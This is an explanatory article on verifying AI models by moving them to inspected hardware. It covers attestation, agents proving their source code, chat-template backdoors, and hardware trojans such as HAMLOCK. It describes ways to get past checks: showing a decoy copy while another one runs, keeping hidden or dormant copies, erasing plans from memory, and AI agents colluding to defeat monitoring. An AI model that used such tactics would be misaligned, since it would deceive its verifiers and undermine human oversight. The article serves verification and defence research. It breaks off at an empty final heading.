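# Copying AI models onto inspected hardware to verify them

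## What it means to copy a model onto inspected hardware

An AI model is stored as a set of files. The largest hold the *weights*, the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture and the code that runs it, determine what it computes. Governments, customers and rival developers may want to check a model before they rely on it. Its files are the natural place to start, but they have to be run on a machine, and that machine may be faulty or rigged. One proposed remedy is for a trusted party to copy the whole model onto hardware it has inspected, run it there and examine everything in it. One of several names for this is *trusted redeployment*.

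Suppose an inspector visits a company that serves a language model to the public. She has a copy of the model's files and computes their *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the files changes. It matches the hash the company registered months earlier. She then questions the live service and gets some answers that never appear when she runs the same files with the same settings on her own machine, however often she repeats the questions. The hash is correct, but it shows only that her files are identical to the registered ones. It doesn't show which files the company's machine loads or what the machine does with them afterwards.

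Something close to this happened by accident at the AI company Anthropic in August and September 2025. Users of its model Claude reported worse answers, and a few who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the trouble to infrastructure alone. Some of the servers use TPUs, Google's *accelerators* (chips for the arithmetic that AI models need). A language model writes in word fragments called tokens, and a misconfiguration on these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A separate bug in the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, sometimes dropped the most probable token. The code that reproduced this bug on TPUs ran correctly on ordinary processors, and the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers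 had debugging tools switched on. The company's own evaluations missed the problem. An attacker could aim for the same effect and choose when it appears.

### What a full copy contains

A deployed system has more layers than the word "model" suggests. The weights are numbers, and the architecture fixes the order and layout of the operations that use them. The running code performs those operations and picks each next token. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and a chat template, itself a small program, arranges the turns of a conversation into the single sequence the model takes as input. The operator usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words) and tools such as a search engine or a code runner, and often a memory that persists between sessions. All of this runs on an operating system, *firmware* (low-level software in a device that controls it,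 starting before the operating system and running beneath it) and chips.

Most of these layers can change the system's behaviour without changing the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered only the template, which is stored in the same file as a downloadable model's weights, so a hash of the weights alone would still have matched. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, but they measured no loss without the phrase.

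Honest mistakes have similar effects. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and vLLM is an open-source program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM. In a test of about 4,000 requests, the model made 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Much of the gap came from the chat template, and some from a parser that was too strict about how the model labelled its calls. The remaining causes were two parts of Moonshot's service that did not come with the published weights, so copying the weights would not reproduce them. The service tidied up the labels in past conversations before the model received them, and a component called the "Enforcer" kept the model from calling tools the request had not offered. After repairs, the model made roughly a thousand successful calls and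 more than 300 invalid ones.

The outer layers can also be copied without the inner ones. An agent's prompt template and tool code are usually called its *harness*, and *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) studies plagiarists who copy the harness and may run it on a different base model.

A full copy has to include everything above the firmware: weights, architecture, running code and its settings, tokenizer, template, system prompt, memory, tools, and any filters or pre-processing in front of the model. It should leave out the original firmware and chips, since the purpose of the move is to run the model without them. Some tools can't be copied. The trusted party can bring a code runner, but has to replace the live web or a customer's database with recordings or a stand-in.

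### The steps

The party that makes a claim about a model is the *prover*, and the party that checks the claim is the *verifier*. The trusted party that receives the copy may be the verifier, a third party or a body that both sides run together. The procedure then goes roughly as follows:

1. The prover freezes the system, so that neither weights nor memory change any more, and hashes every file in it.
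2. The prover transfers the files. The trusted party hashes them again on its own machines, because a compromised machine could report the right hash for a file that it never runs.
3. The trusted party loads the system onto *inspected hardware*, meaning machines whose origin, design or physical structure it has checked to a stated standard. It installs its own firmware and, where it can, rebuilds the running code from source.
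4. The two sides give the same inputs to the original and the copy, and compare the outputs.
5. The trusted party examines the contents. It reads the code and prompts, records the model's internal values while it runs, and searches for hidden behaviour.
6. The trusted party either returns a verdict or keeps the new copy in service.

Comparing outputs takes modest computing resources. Moonshot AI found "widespread" differences between its own service and other companies' hosting of its models, and published a set of tests that expose them. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that a full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Interpreting the result is harder. A mismatch may mean that the original's hardware is rigged, that the copy lacks a layer, or merely that someone got a setting wrong, which caused a significant portion of the odd scores that users had reported to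 Moonshot. A match covers only the inputs tested, at the time of the test. During Anthropic's compiler bug, for example, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

### A verdict or a replacement

If the copy stays in service, users interact with the machine that the trusted party inspected, and faults in the old machine's hardware no longer affect them. But if the trusted party only returns a verdict, users keep using the old machine, which the verdict doesn't cover. Suppose the old machine's accelerator has a hidden malicious function. The copy runs on clean chips that lack this function, so it passes every test. The trusted party truthfully reports that it found nothing, and people become less suspicious of the old machine even though it is still compromised.

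Ordinary evaluations already have a version of this problem. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that evaluators often cannot be confident that they tested the model in question, or that nobody changed it after it passed. A verdict on a copy applies to the model in use only if somebody retires the original or shows that it still matches the copy. One way to show this is *re-execution*, in which the verifier records samples of the original's live work, runs them again on the inspected hardware and compares the results. These checks must continue for as long as the original is in use, and the prover must not know in advance which samples the verifier will pick.

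### The cost of copying

The copying itself is easy. Take a model with a trillion weights, which is the size that *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* gives for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. At one byte per weight it fills one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second the transfer takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds},$$

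which is a little over 13 minutes. The security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated in mid-2025 that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Three trillion weights at two bytes each would need 80 minutes. Running the copy takes more equipment, since Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, and the trusted party needs that many inspected accelerators and a network between them. None of this is beyond a well-funded institute. The difficulty lies in trust, and the move does very different things to different threats:

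| Threat | What the move does to it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered chip | Leaves it behind | The new chips may have faults of their own; the old machine still has its fault |
| Tampered firmware | Leaves it behind, if the trusted party installs its own | The same |
| Substituted model (the prover hands over one model and serves another) | Removes it if the copy replaces the original | After a mere verdict, only comparison with the original's outputs can expose it |
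| Undeclared second copy | Nothing | The other copy runs on, unexamined |
| Model backdoor | Carries it across intact, but opens every byte to study | The search may miss it |
| Untrustworthy inspector | Creates the threat | Theft of the model, or a false verdict |

Copying a model onto inspected hardware helps most when the original hardware has been tampered with. *Evil from Within* (2023) notes that a backdoor wholly inside an accelerator bypasses "all software and model integrity checks", so reading the model's files won't reveal it. Moving the model to another accelerator avoids the backdoor, provided the new one hasn't been tampered with too. But bunnie studios' *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem* argues that sufficiently complex hardware is "not practical to verify, whether open or closed". On that view, "inspected" can only mean inspected to some standard,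 and anyone relying on the copy needs to know which standard was used.

A *model backdoor*, by contrast, is hidden behaviour stored in the model and activated by a trigger, so copying the model's files also copies the backdoor. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers coding models that turn malicious when given a single passphrase, or only when several triggers occur together.

Inspection also cannot reach second copies of a model, because they are somewhere else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking declared uses of computing power from showing that no undeclared uses exist, for example in hidden data centres. Even a perfect inspection of a declared model, perhaps on one of the jointly secured "trusted clusters" they want states to build, completes only part of the first task. The number of copies matters because AI systems "can copy,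 split, merge, and swarm at will", as *How to Count AIs* puts it. Inspection can also miss what a model did earlier. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that even for someone who examines an agent's internals, it would take substantial resources to make sure that the agent had not already secretly changed something in its environment.

The only new threat comes from the inspector, who could keep a copy of the model. ploeh blog's *Secret agentic AI* (2026) observes that an owner who gives a third party access to ordinary source code cannot detect whether the third party keeps a copy. The same is true of weights, which Ammann and Dalrymple count as a developer's most valuable intellectual property. A prover therefore has good reason to refuse the procedure even if its model is clean.

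### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) is the classic source of the suspicion that an inspector's own instruments might mislead her. In this Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, presented what he called "the cutest program I ever wrote". His example involves a C compiler that is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to build the next one.

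Thompson first altered the compiler so that it added a secret password of his whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations into the result. After compiling this version once and installing the binary as the official compiler, he could delete both alterations from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another corrupted compiler, with "no trace in source anywhere".

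He added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, even hardware microcode, and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels. For someone checking a model, the machine that computes the hash and displays the files is this kind of tool. If the machine is compromised, every check she runs on it may falsely pass.

David A. Wheeler's PhD dissertation describes diverse double-compiling, a defense against Thompson's compiler attack that resembles trusted redeployment. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit by bit with the suspect binary. If the build process is repeatable and the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, the two are identical. The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same backdoor. Inspected hardware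 has to meet the same condition, so a second machine from the same compromised supplier is of little use. The analogy doesn't extend to the model's weights, because nobody wrote them and so there is no readable source from which to rebuild them and compare.

### Attestation, the main alternative

The verifier can also leave the model where it is and rely on *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about which software it is running. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the hardware computes hashes of the start-up process, the operating system and the program, and signs them with a private key that it protects. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values she expects. She gets those values by auditing the program's source and building it herself, which works if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the source gets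 the same binary. Attestation usually comes with a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged industry and academia to develop such security features for AI accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside auditors could then test a model without direct access to its weights.

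Attestation has advantages over copying because the developer does not have to hand over the weights and the evidence concerns the machine that is actually in service. But the verifier must trust the chip's maker, its supply chain and the secrecy of the signing key. An attestation also covers only software, so a chip with a malicious circuit can still sign an accurate list of the programs it is running.

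Secure enclaves are even more vulnerable to someone with physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, in which an attacker who has also compromised the operating system's kernel places a small device between a memory chip and its motherboard slot. The attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope for its protections. A cloud customer who mainly fears remote hackers may accept that exclusion, but a verifier who suspects the building's owner cannot.

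## AI agents that let others inspect a copy of them

The prover could also be an AI agent that is negotiating for somebody and wants to convince another agent that it will keep its promises. Humans can offer little beyond their word and their reputation, but a software agent is a set of files, so in principle it could hand them over for the other side to read. Most of the writing on this idea concerns AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least about as capable as people across most tasks). The main difficulty, which the inspector also had with the company's language model, is that the files may pass inspection but not be the ones the machine runs.

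Rational parties often end up with outcomes that none of them wanted. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other available outcome. An example is a war that ends in a border both sides could have agreed on beforehand. The two standard explanations for such wars in political science are that neither side can bind itself to a peaceful deal and that each side gains by misrepresenting its strength. An AI agent that let others inspect a copy of it might avoid both problems.

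### Programs that read each other

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each.

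In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had the players submit programs instead of moves. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other as a file. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. A pair of programs with this property is a *program equilibrium*. Tennenholtz also proved that in any game, programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if all the others set out to punish it.

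The rule is fragile, since two programs meant to cooperate will defect against each other if they differ by a single character. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. With a small probability it cooperates without simulating, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Other researchers use proofs instead of simulations. The program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the maximum length is large enough, two copies of DUPOC both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have formalized this theory so that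 a computer can check it.

Language models can already play games in which each player can read the other's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote strategies in Python for games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some of the strategies parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it. But these programs were short scripts, which are far easier to read than the language models that wrote them.

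### Copies and conditional disclosure

In the 2022 series of posts *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider that AGIs could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until they understood what commitments were in place. To limit the information that leaks, the copies can inspect one another and send back only what is needed for the bargain.

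That restriction can keep a seller's lowest price private. Suppose an agent asks 100 for a patent but would accept 60. A buyer who can read the whole agent will find the 60 and offer 61. If the two copies instead meet on a closed machine, and the only message that leaves it is "this seller will deliver once paid", the buyer doesn't learn the lowest price.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) worked out the theory for agents with secrets of this kind. Their main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks weakness is likely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 will reject. Country 2 could invite inspectors to show that it is strong, but they would also discover which of two places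 is its weak point. As long as country 1 has to guess the place, it won't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. An inspection would remove the need to guess, so country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though it could have proved its strength.

The remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a "commitment device" that fixes what that side will do and reveal, depending on the devices the others submit. Country 2's device reveals its information only to a device that is bound to offer a fair split and not exploit the weak point. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that with such devices, the players can reach any feasible outcome that each of them expects to be at least as good as being punished, including all the efficient outcomes, without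 a mediator.

The proof relies on two strong assumptions, that a player may stay silent but cannot disclose anything false, and that every device responds to the devices the other players actually submitted. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper bound on cooperation and describe the abilities it requires as "inaccessible to current systems". *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) cautions that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

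### Is the copy genuine?

In the comments on the 2022 proposal, a reader asked how anyone would verify that they had received a true copy. A co-author agreed that this was important and that the case for optimism could be overstated. The co-author wrote that there was plenty of work on games between programs that can read each other's code, but none that really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other's actual code. The proposal assumed that AGIs might solve the practical problems in ways people can't anticipate, but the co-author conceded that AGIs might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

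Nisan Stiennon put the objection more sharply in a comment included in *Proof of Collusion*, an essay on how cryptography might help AIs cooperate. An agent can write the program DUPOC and show it to you as its own source code. You check the program, find nothing wrong and cooperate, but the agent then defects. Every proof about DUPOC was correct, but nobody had proved that the agent used DUPOC to decide.

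In Tennenholtz's model, players can't show one program and run another, because the shared computer executes the same text that the other program reads. If they could do so without penalty, the opponent's move would depend only on the program shown. Secretly running "always defect" instead of cooperating would then raise a player's payoff from 3 to 5 if the opponent cooperates, or from 0 to 1 if the opponent defects. Both players would therefore defect in every equilibrium, as they would if they had never exchanged code.

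Even the newer models leave out the possibility of forgery. Duclaux and colleagues regard full transparency as a strong assumption and give each program only a partial picture of its opponent, such as black-box queries might provide. That picture can be imprecise, but the opponent can't forge it because it still depends on the opponent's actual program.

In practice a fake is neither certain nor impossible, so it helps to put numbers on it. Suppose that the copy shown is fake with probability $q$, that a fake always defects, and that a genuine agent cooperates only if the receiver does. Cooperating then gives the receiver

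$$3(1-q) + 0 \cdot q = 3(1-q),$$

while refusing gives 1. Cooperation pays if $3(1-q) > 1$, that is, if $q < 2/3$. A receiver could suspect that more than half of all copies are fake and still do well to cooperate.

That limit on $q$ is higher than it would be in most real cases, because the worst outcome here is zero. If being betrayed has a payoff of −20, the condition becomes $3(1-q) - 20q > 1$, and $q$ has to be below $2/23$, or about 9%. An agent that risks losing everything can accept almost no doubt about the copy.

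Treating $q$ as fixed is also too optimistic, since the other side chooses whether to cheat. With the original payoffs, an undetected fake earns 5 and an honest copy earns 3, so without any checks $q$ will drift towards 1. Suppose a check catches fakes with probability $d$ and never rejects a genuine copy, and the receiver defects against anyone it catches. A cheater's expected payoff is then $5(1-d) + d = 5 - 4d$, which is less than 3 once $d$ is above one half. The check can be imperfect, but it has to provide evidence about which program the other side is running, because reading the copy more carefully doesn't help if the copy is a decoy.

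### Other copies, and the risk to the agent

Instead of providing a copy, the agent could let others inspect the original by giving them access to the code and weights on the device it is communicating from. Another comment on the 2022 proposal gave two reasons why this isn't enough.

The agent on the device may be a modified copy. The original, which may be more capable, could be running somewhere else, or there may be many other copies. Some could be offline, set to start on a certain date or after some event. The other side would have to keep track of all of them, not just the one it can inspect. An agent's promise not to build weapons is worth little if another copy that made no such promise can build them.

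Granting access is also dangerous for the agent, especially if it has no copies elsewhere. Whoever can read and copy the agent can study how to beat it at bargaining. An agent with hidden copies risks less than an honest agent with only one, so willingness to be inspected is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

Inspectors could also run the copy and watch what it does, instead of reading its weights. But the copy may work out that it is in a simulation and change its behavior. It is hard to tell whether its real preferences can be recovered from the weights without running it.

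### Tying the copy to the agent

The simplest remedy is to run both agents on a machine owned by a neutral third party, which lets each side read the files the machine is executing. This recreates Tennenholtz's shared computer, and it is possible today for small programs. But it only covers what the agents do through that machine. Tennenholtz noted that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out their decisions. If an agent's owner keeps control of its bank accounts and factories, the owner can ignore whatever the agent agrees to. The third party would have to hold those assets too, and if both sides trusted it that much, it could enforce an ordinary contract instead.

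Another remedy is to build a new agent while both sides watch. This idea is older than most of the literature above. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists two threads that Dai, a cryptographer and computer engineer, started on the mailing list SL4: "prove your source code" on 14 July 2008 and "trade or merge?" two days later. On 31 July 2009 he published "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation" on the forum LessWrong, where he credits Tim Freeman with the procedure for proving one's code and presents the merger of two AIs as his own extension of it.

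In Freeman's procedure, agent A agrees to be replaced by a new machine, A′. A and B monitor its construction together, and both see that it runs the agreed source code. A then gives A′ everything it controls and shuts down. In Dai's version, B also hands over its resources and shuts down, so a single machine acts for both. He called the underlying technology "secure joint construction" and conjectured that AIs that can merge this way could reach exactly the same agreements as AIs that know each other's source code.

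Of all these proposals, Freeman's comes closest to trusted redeployment in which the copy replaces the original. To address the worry that one side might merge and the other hold back, Dai suggested that the two agents program the joint machine to carry out the deal only if both hand over their resources. If only one does, the machine acts exactly as that agent would have acted alone, so neither loses anything by going first.

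Joint construction leaves some problems unsolved. A must show that it shut down and kept nothing back, which again raises the problem of other copies. Both sides must be able to observe the work, which may be infeasible for agents that are far apart. They also need chips that neither has tampered with. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist.

The remaining remedy relies on timing and doesn't require the parties to meet. Suppose Alice knows exactly how a certain processor works. She sends Carol a program that takes ten seconds to unpack itself on that processor. As it finishes unpacking, the program generates a secret and uses it to open an authenticated channel back to Alice. If the answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the processor would need 20, the program probably ran on the genuine processor. If it didn't, Carol must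 have a rigged chip or a faster simulator than any Alice knows of.

This is clever but establishes little. Signals in optical fibre cover about 100,000 kilometres in half a second, more than enough for a round trip to the far side of the Earth. So Alice learns that a genuine processor answered from somewhere, but not whether Carol's agent makes its decisions there. She could try to rule out hidden programs by keeping the rest of Carol's computers busy. If Carol's machines can do $A$ operations per second and the declared agent needs $B$, Alice can use up the other $A - B$ by demanding solutions to a stream of puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. But she has to know $A$, and her figure would be too low if Carol had a secret data centre. Carol could also free up capacity by finding a faster way to run the declared agent.

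Stiennon thought a combination of methods could show that the agent on display is the one in charge. He listed secure enclaves, secure boot (in which a machine starts only approved software), audits of chip factories and compact proofs about chip designs. Most of these methods concern hardware, and enclaves are least reliable when the party being inspected owns the machine, as it does here.

### What an opened agent would reveal

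An agent might learn little from inspecting even a genuine copy of another agent. Leskelä traces the idea of agents reading each other's source code to a time when many people expected advanced AI to have an elegant design with compact, explicit goals. Systems produced by large-scale training may instead be as messy as brains. She writes that a human couldn't use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action, let alone what it will want in an hour. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet years of work on their wiring diagram have left most of its function unexplained. AI systems could be worse than humans at reading one another, because humans share an evolutionary history, while AIs trained in different ways may have little in common.

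The comparison may be too pessimistic. A snapshot of a brain can't be restarted, but anyone with a complete copy of an AI can run it as often as they like on any inputs. Leskelä also acknowledges that advanced agents might redesign themselves to be readable if this won them better deals. In that case, AI systems would be poor at making credible promises at first but become much better at it later.

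Her worry about what an agent did before the inspection applies no matter how readable agents become. An agent could set up an automatic process to seize a disputed asset next month, then delete the plan from its own memory. Its promise not to seize the asset would then be sincere, and someone who could read the agent perfectly would find nothing wrong, but the process would still seize the asset. She thinks it would be "impossibly strict" to also require agents to disclose everything relevant about the world, since even tiny differences in what two agents believe might matter.

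Leskelä suggests that the agents could pool their resources to build an arbitrator, a far more capable system used solely to judge whether each agent intends to keep its promises. If they build it together, no single agent can easily bias it. The arbitrator would probably have to examine each agent's origins and past behaviour as well as its internals. It would also have to keep growing as the agents grew, and might take more resources than the extra deals are worth. A less demanding arrangement relies on existing trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, A and C can deal with each other through B.

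She expects verification to favour cooperation over extortion, because verifying takes work from both sides. An agent that wants to trade has a reason to put effort into inspecting its partner, but the target of a threat has no reason to help the other side prove that the threat is real.

Cooperation between AIs is not always good for people, though. Some safety methods depend on one AI criticising or monitoring another, and they fail if the two make a deal. Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments that agents cooperated more when they knew more about each other. They treat this cooperation as a model of collusion, and conclude that the designers of such safety methods should control how much the agents can find out about one another.

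## An accelerator that swaps a model's weights while it runs

Agents that meet on a neutral machine need chips that nobody has tampered with. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a hidden circuit to a commercial accelerator design. The circuit replaced 30 of a traffic-sign model's weights while the accelerator was loading them, leaving the model's files unchanged. The model still classified ordinary signs about as accurately as before, but it usually classified a stop sign as "right of way" if the picture contained a certain patch.

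Such a circuit is a *hardware trojan*, a malicious change made to a circuit during its design or manufacture, and the patch is its trigger. A hardware trojan is one kind of *hardware backdoor*, a hidden malicious function in a chip or device.

### A dormant circuit

The idea of attacking neural networks this way was a few years old. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, put trojans into an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of small networks that read handwritten digits. The networks then classified an input the researchers chose as whatever class they wanted, and tests on ordinary data did not reveal the trojans. Many early designs assumed that the attacker knows the model when the factory makes the chip, but customers may not have trained their models when they buy an accelerator.

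Warnecke and colleagues therefore designed a trojan that is inactive when the chip leaves the factory and that an attacker can program later. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains the model, works out which weights to change and loads the new values into the trojan. The trojan then swaps in those values whenever the chip runs that model, and stays idle when the chip runs any other.

The accelerator is too small to hold a whole model, so the device's main processor keeps the weights in ordinary memory and the accelerator loads them into a small buffer a portion at a time. The trojan sits on the path into that buffer and holds a short list of memory locations and substitute values. When the accelerator loads from a listed location, the trojan passes on the substitute value, and it leaves all other data unchanged. The accelerator then computes correctly, but with different weights from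 those in the model's files.

The trojan can also store few replacement weights, so the researchers needed a backdoor that changes very few of them. They took a copy of the model and retrained its last layer to give the wrong answer when the patch was present, with a penalty for changing weights. They needed only 30 photographs of stop signs, taken in their own city, and not the original training data. With a patch covering 2.25% of the image, an older method needed 1,092 changes to fool the model nine times out of ten, while theirs needed 80. With a patch covering 6.25%, their method needed only seven, though a larger patch is easier to notice on a real sign.

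### Results on the device

The demonstration used an accelerator design from the chip company Xilinx, running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Such accelerators store each weight in eight bits instead of the usual 32, which saves time and memory but lowers accuracy, in this case from 97.43% to 94.49% before the backdoor was active. With the backdoor active, accuracy stayed at around 94%, so a drop in accuracy would not have revealed the trojan.

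Compression also weakened the backdoor, and seven changes were no longer enough. The researchers tried up to 100, and the success rate levelled off at about 83% after 40. They chose 30 changes, with which the model misclassified 78.15% of the stop signs that had the patch. The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 200 by 200, or 6.25% of the image. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and added no run time.

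Warnecke and colleagues say the 30 weights the trojan changed are 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage fits only the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights. The whole network has many millions, so the trojan changed a far smaller share of the model.

As a shortcut, the researchers loaded the substitute weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden programming interface, which they did not build. They argue that the attack would carry over easily to fixed chips such as Google's TPU, because its architecture is similar.

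### Why file checks find nothing

Hashes of the model's files and of the weights in the device's main memory would both match, because both places hold the original weights. The substitute weights exist only inside the accelerator, where the rest of the system can't read them. Attestation doesn't detect them either, because it covers only software.

Scanners that search a model for backdoors fail for the same reason. One common method looks for a small pattern that pushes images of many kinds into a single class. If an inspector runs it on her own computer, it examines a model that has no backdoor and correctly finds none. She could instead monitor the model's internal values on the suspect device, but Warnecke and colleagues point out that this adds so much work that it defeats the purpose of an accelerator.

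They suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same compressed model running in software. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, but it wouldn't identify the trigger. The tester may not need the trigger to find a mismatch. The trojan swaps the weights for every image, with or without the patch, so the model's class scores could shift slightly even for ordinary signs. The tester has a much better chance of catching this by comparing the raw scores bit by bit, provided that the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, because the final labels will probably still match.

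### HAMLOCK, a backdoor in two halves

A trojan that does not act on ordinary inputs would pass even that comparison. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a "hardware-model logically combined attack" that divides the work between the model and the chip. The team, from the universities of Tennessee and Florida, presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

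The attacker first edits the model so that one to three of its neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger, which in these experiments is a square of 3 by 3 pixels. The rest of the model still classifies the image correctly, so the edit alone does not cause a wrong answer. A small circuit in the chip, which cannot detect the trigger by itself, monitors those neurons. If their values cross a threshold, a second circuit forces the wrong answer by raising the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

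Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of photographs. On the rigged chip, the one-neuron version succeeded on every image with the trigger, and the three-neuron version succeeded on 93% to 100% of them. On clean hardware, the same edited models gave the attacker's class for at most 0.6% of those images. The edits lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than three percentage points. The added circuits increased the accelerators' area by at most 0.10% and their power use by at most 3.39%, with the largest power increase on the smallest of the three accelerators.

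The team also ran standard defences on the edited models. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, flagged none of them, but both also missed the ordinary software backdoor that the team used for comparison, so this is weak evidence that the edits are unusually hard to detect. Two other methods, which try to detect inputs that carry a trigger, give a fairer test. They caught between 81% and 100% of the triggered images when the model had the ordinary backdoor, but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK. Retraining didn't remove the edits either, because the model already labels triggered images correctly and there is no error for retraining to correct.

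The claim that the chip's half is undetectable has weaker support. The researchers did not manufacture the chip, and they estimated its area and power with design software. They argued that physical tests would miss the circuits because they are small, but they did not run any such tests. They also note that the circuit could include a counter that keeps it idle until the chip has run for months, so it would pass any acceptance test.

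### Moving both models to a clean chip

Moving the traffic-sign model to an accelerator without the trojan removes the backdoor, even if the trusted party has no skill in finding backdoors and never learns that there was one. No other check on the model's files does this. A new accelerator from the same compromised supplier might contain the same trojan, but the trojan would stay idle until somebody programmed it.

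HAMLOCK also stops working on a clean chip, since nothing there responds to the altered neurons. But those neurons are part of the model, so they are copied with it. The trusted party runs its tests, sees correct answers even on images with the trigger, and approves the model. Its approval applies to a particular set of files, which it would identify by their hash. If another customer installs those files on a chip with the matching circuit, the attack works again, and the customer has less reason to suspect it because the model was approved.

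Whether the trusted party could find the edits depends on when they were made. If the owner trained the model and the chip supplier edited it during installation, the owner still has a clean original, and comparing it with the installed weights would expose the changes. But that requires extracting the files from the finished device, which Amgain and colleagues call practically impossible, in part because FPGAs usually encrypt their configuration. If the trusted party copies the owner's files instead, it gets a clean model but learns nothing about what the device was running.

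If the owner downloaded a model that already contained the edits, there may be no clean version to compare it with, and the inspector then has to search the weights themselves. Amgain and colleagues concede that someone who examined individual neurons in the first layer might notice the simplest version of the edits, so the three-neuron version spreads them over randomly chosen layers. Even an inspector who finds such a neuron may not recognise it as malicious, because image models contain many neurons that respond to a particular pattern, and this one has no visible effect on the model's answers.

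### What an attacker needs

The first attack requires access at two separate times. Somebody has to add the trojan before or during manufacture. That could be the accelerator's designer, a supplier of part of the design, someone who intercepts the design files on their way to the factory, or the factory itself. Later, somebody has to extract the model from a finished device and program the trojan, perhaps while a car is in a workshop or through a remote update. The people at each stage don't need to know the details of the others' work.

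Warnecke and colleagues admit that this takes significant capabilities, but think states and multinational corporations could do it. They also note that an attacker could put the trojan in every car and arm it in only a few. Testing one car would then be weak evidence about another with the same chip and model.

HAMLOCK's attacker doesn't need to touch the device after delivery but does need control of both the model's weights and the circuit that runs them. The attacker would typically be a supplier that receives a customer's model and builds or configures a custom chip to run it. This arrangement is common for small devices, and it gives the supplier a legitimate reason to handle both. In either attack, somebody must also get the trigger in front of the camera.

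### The public record

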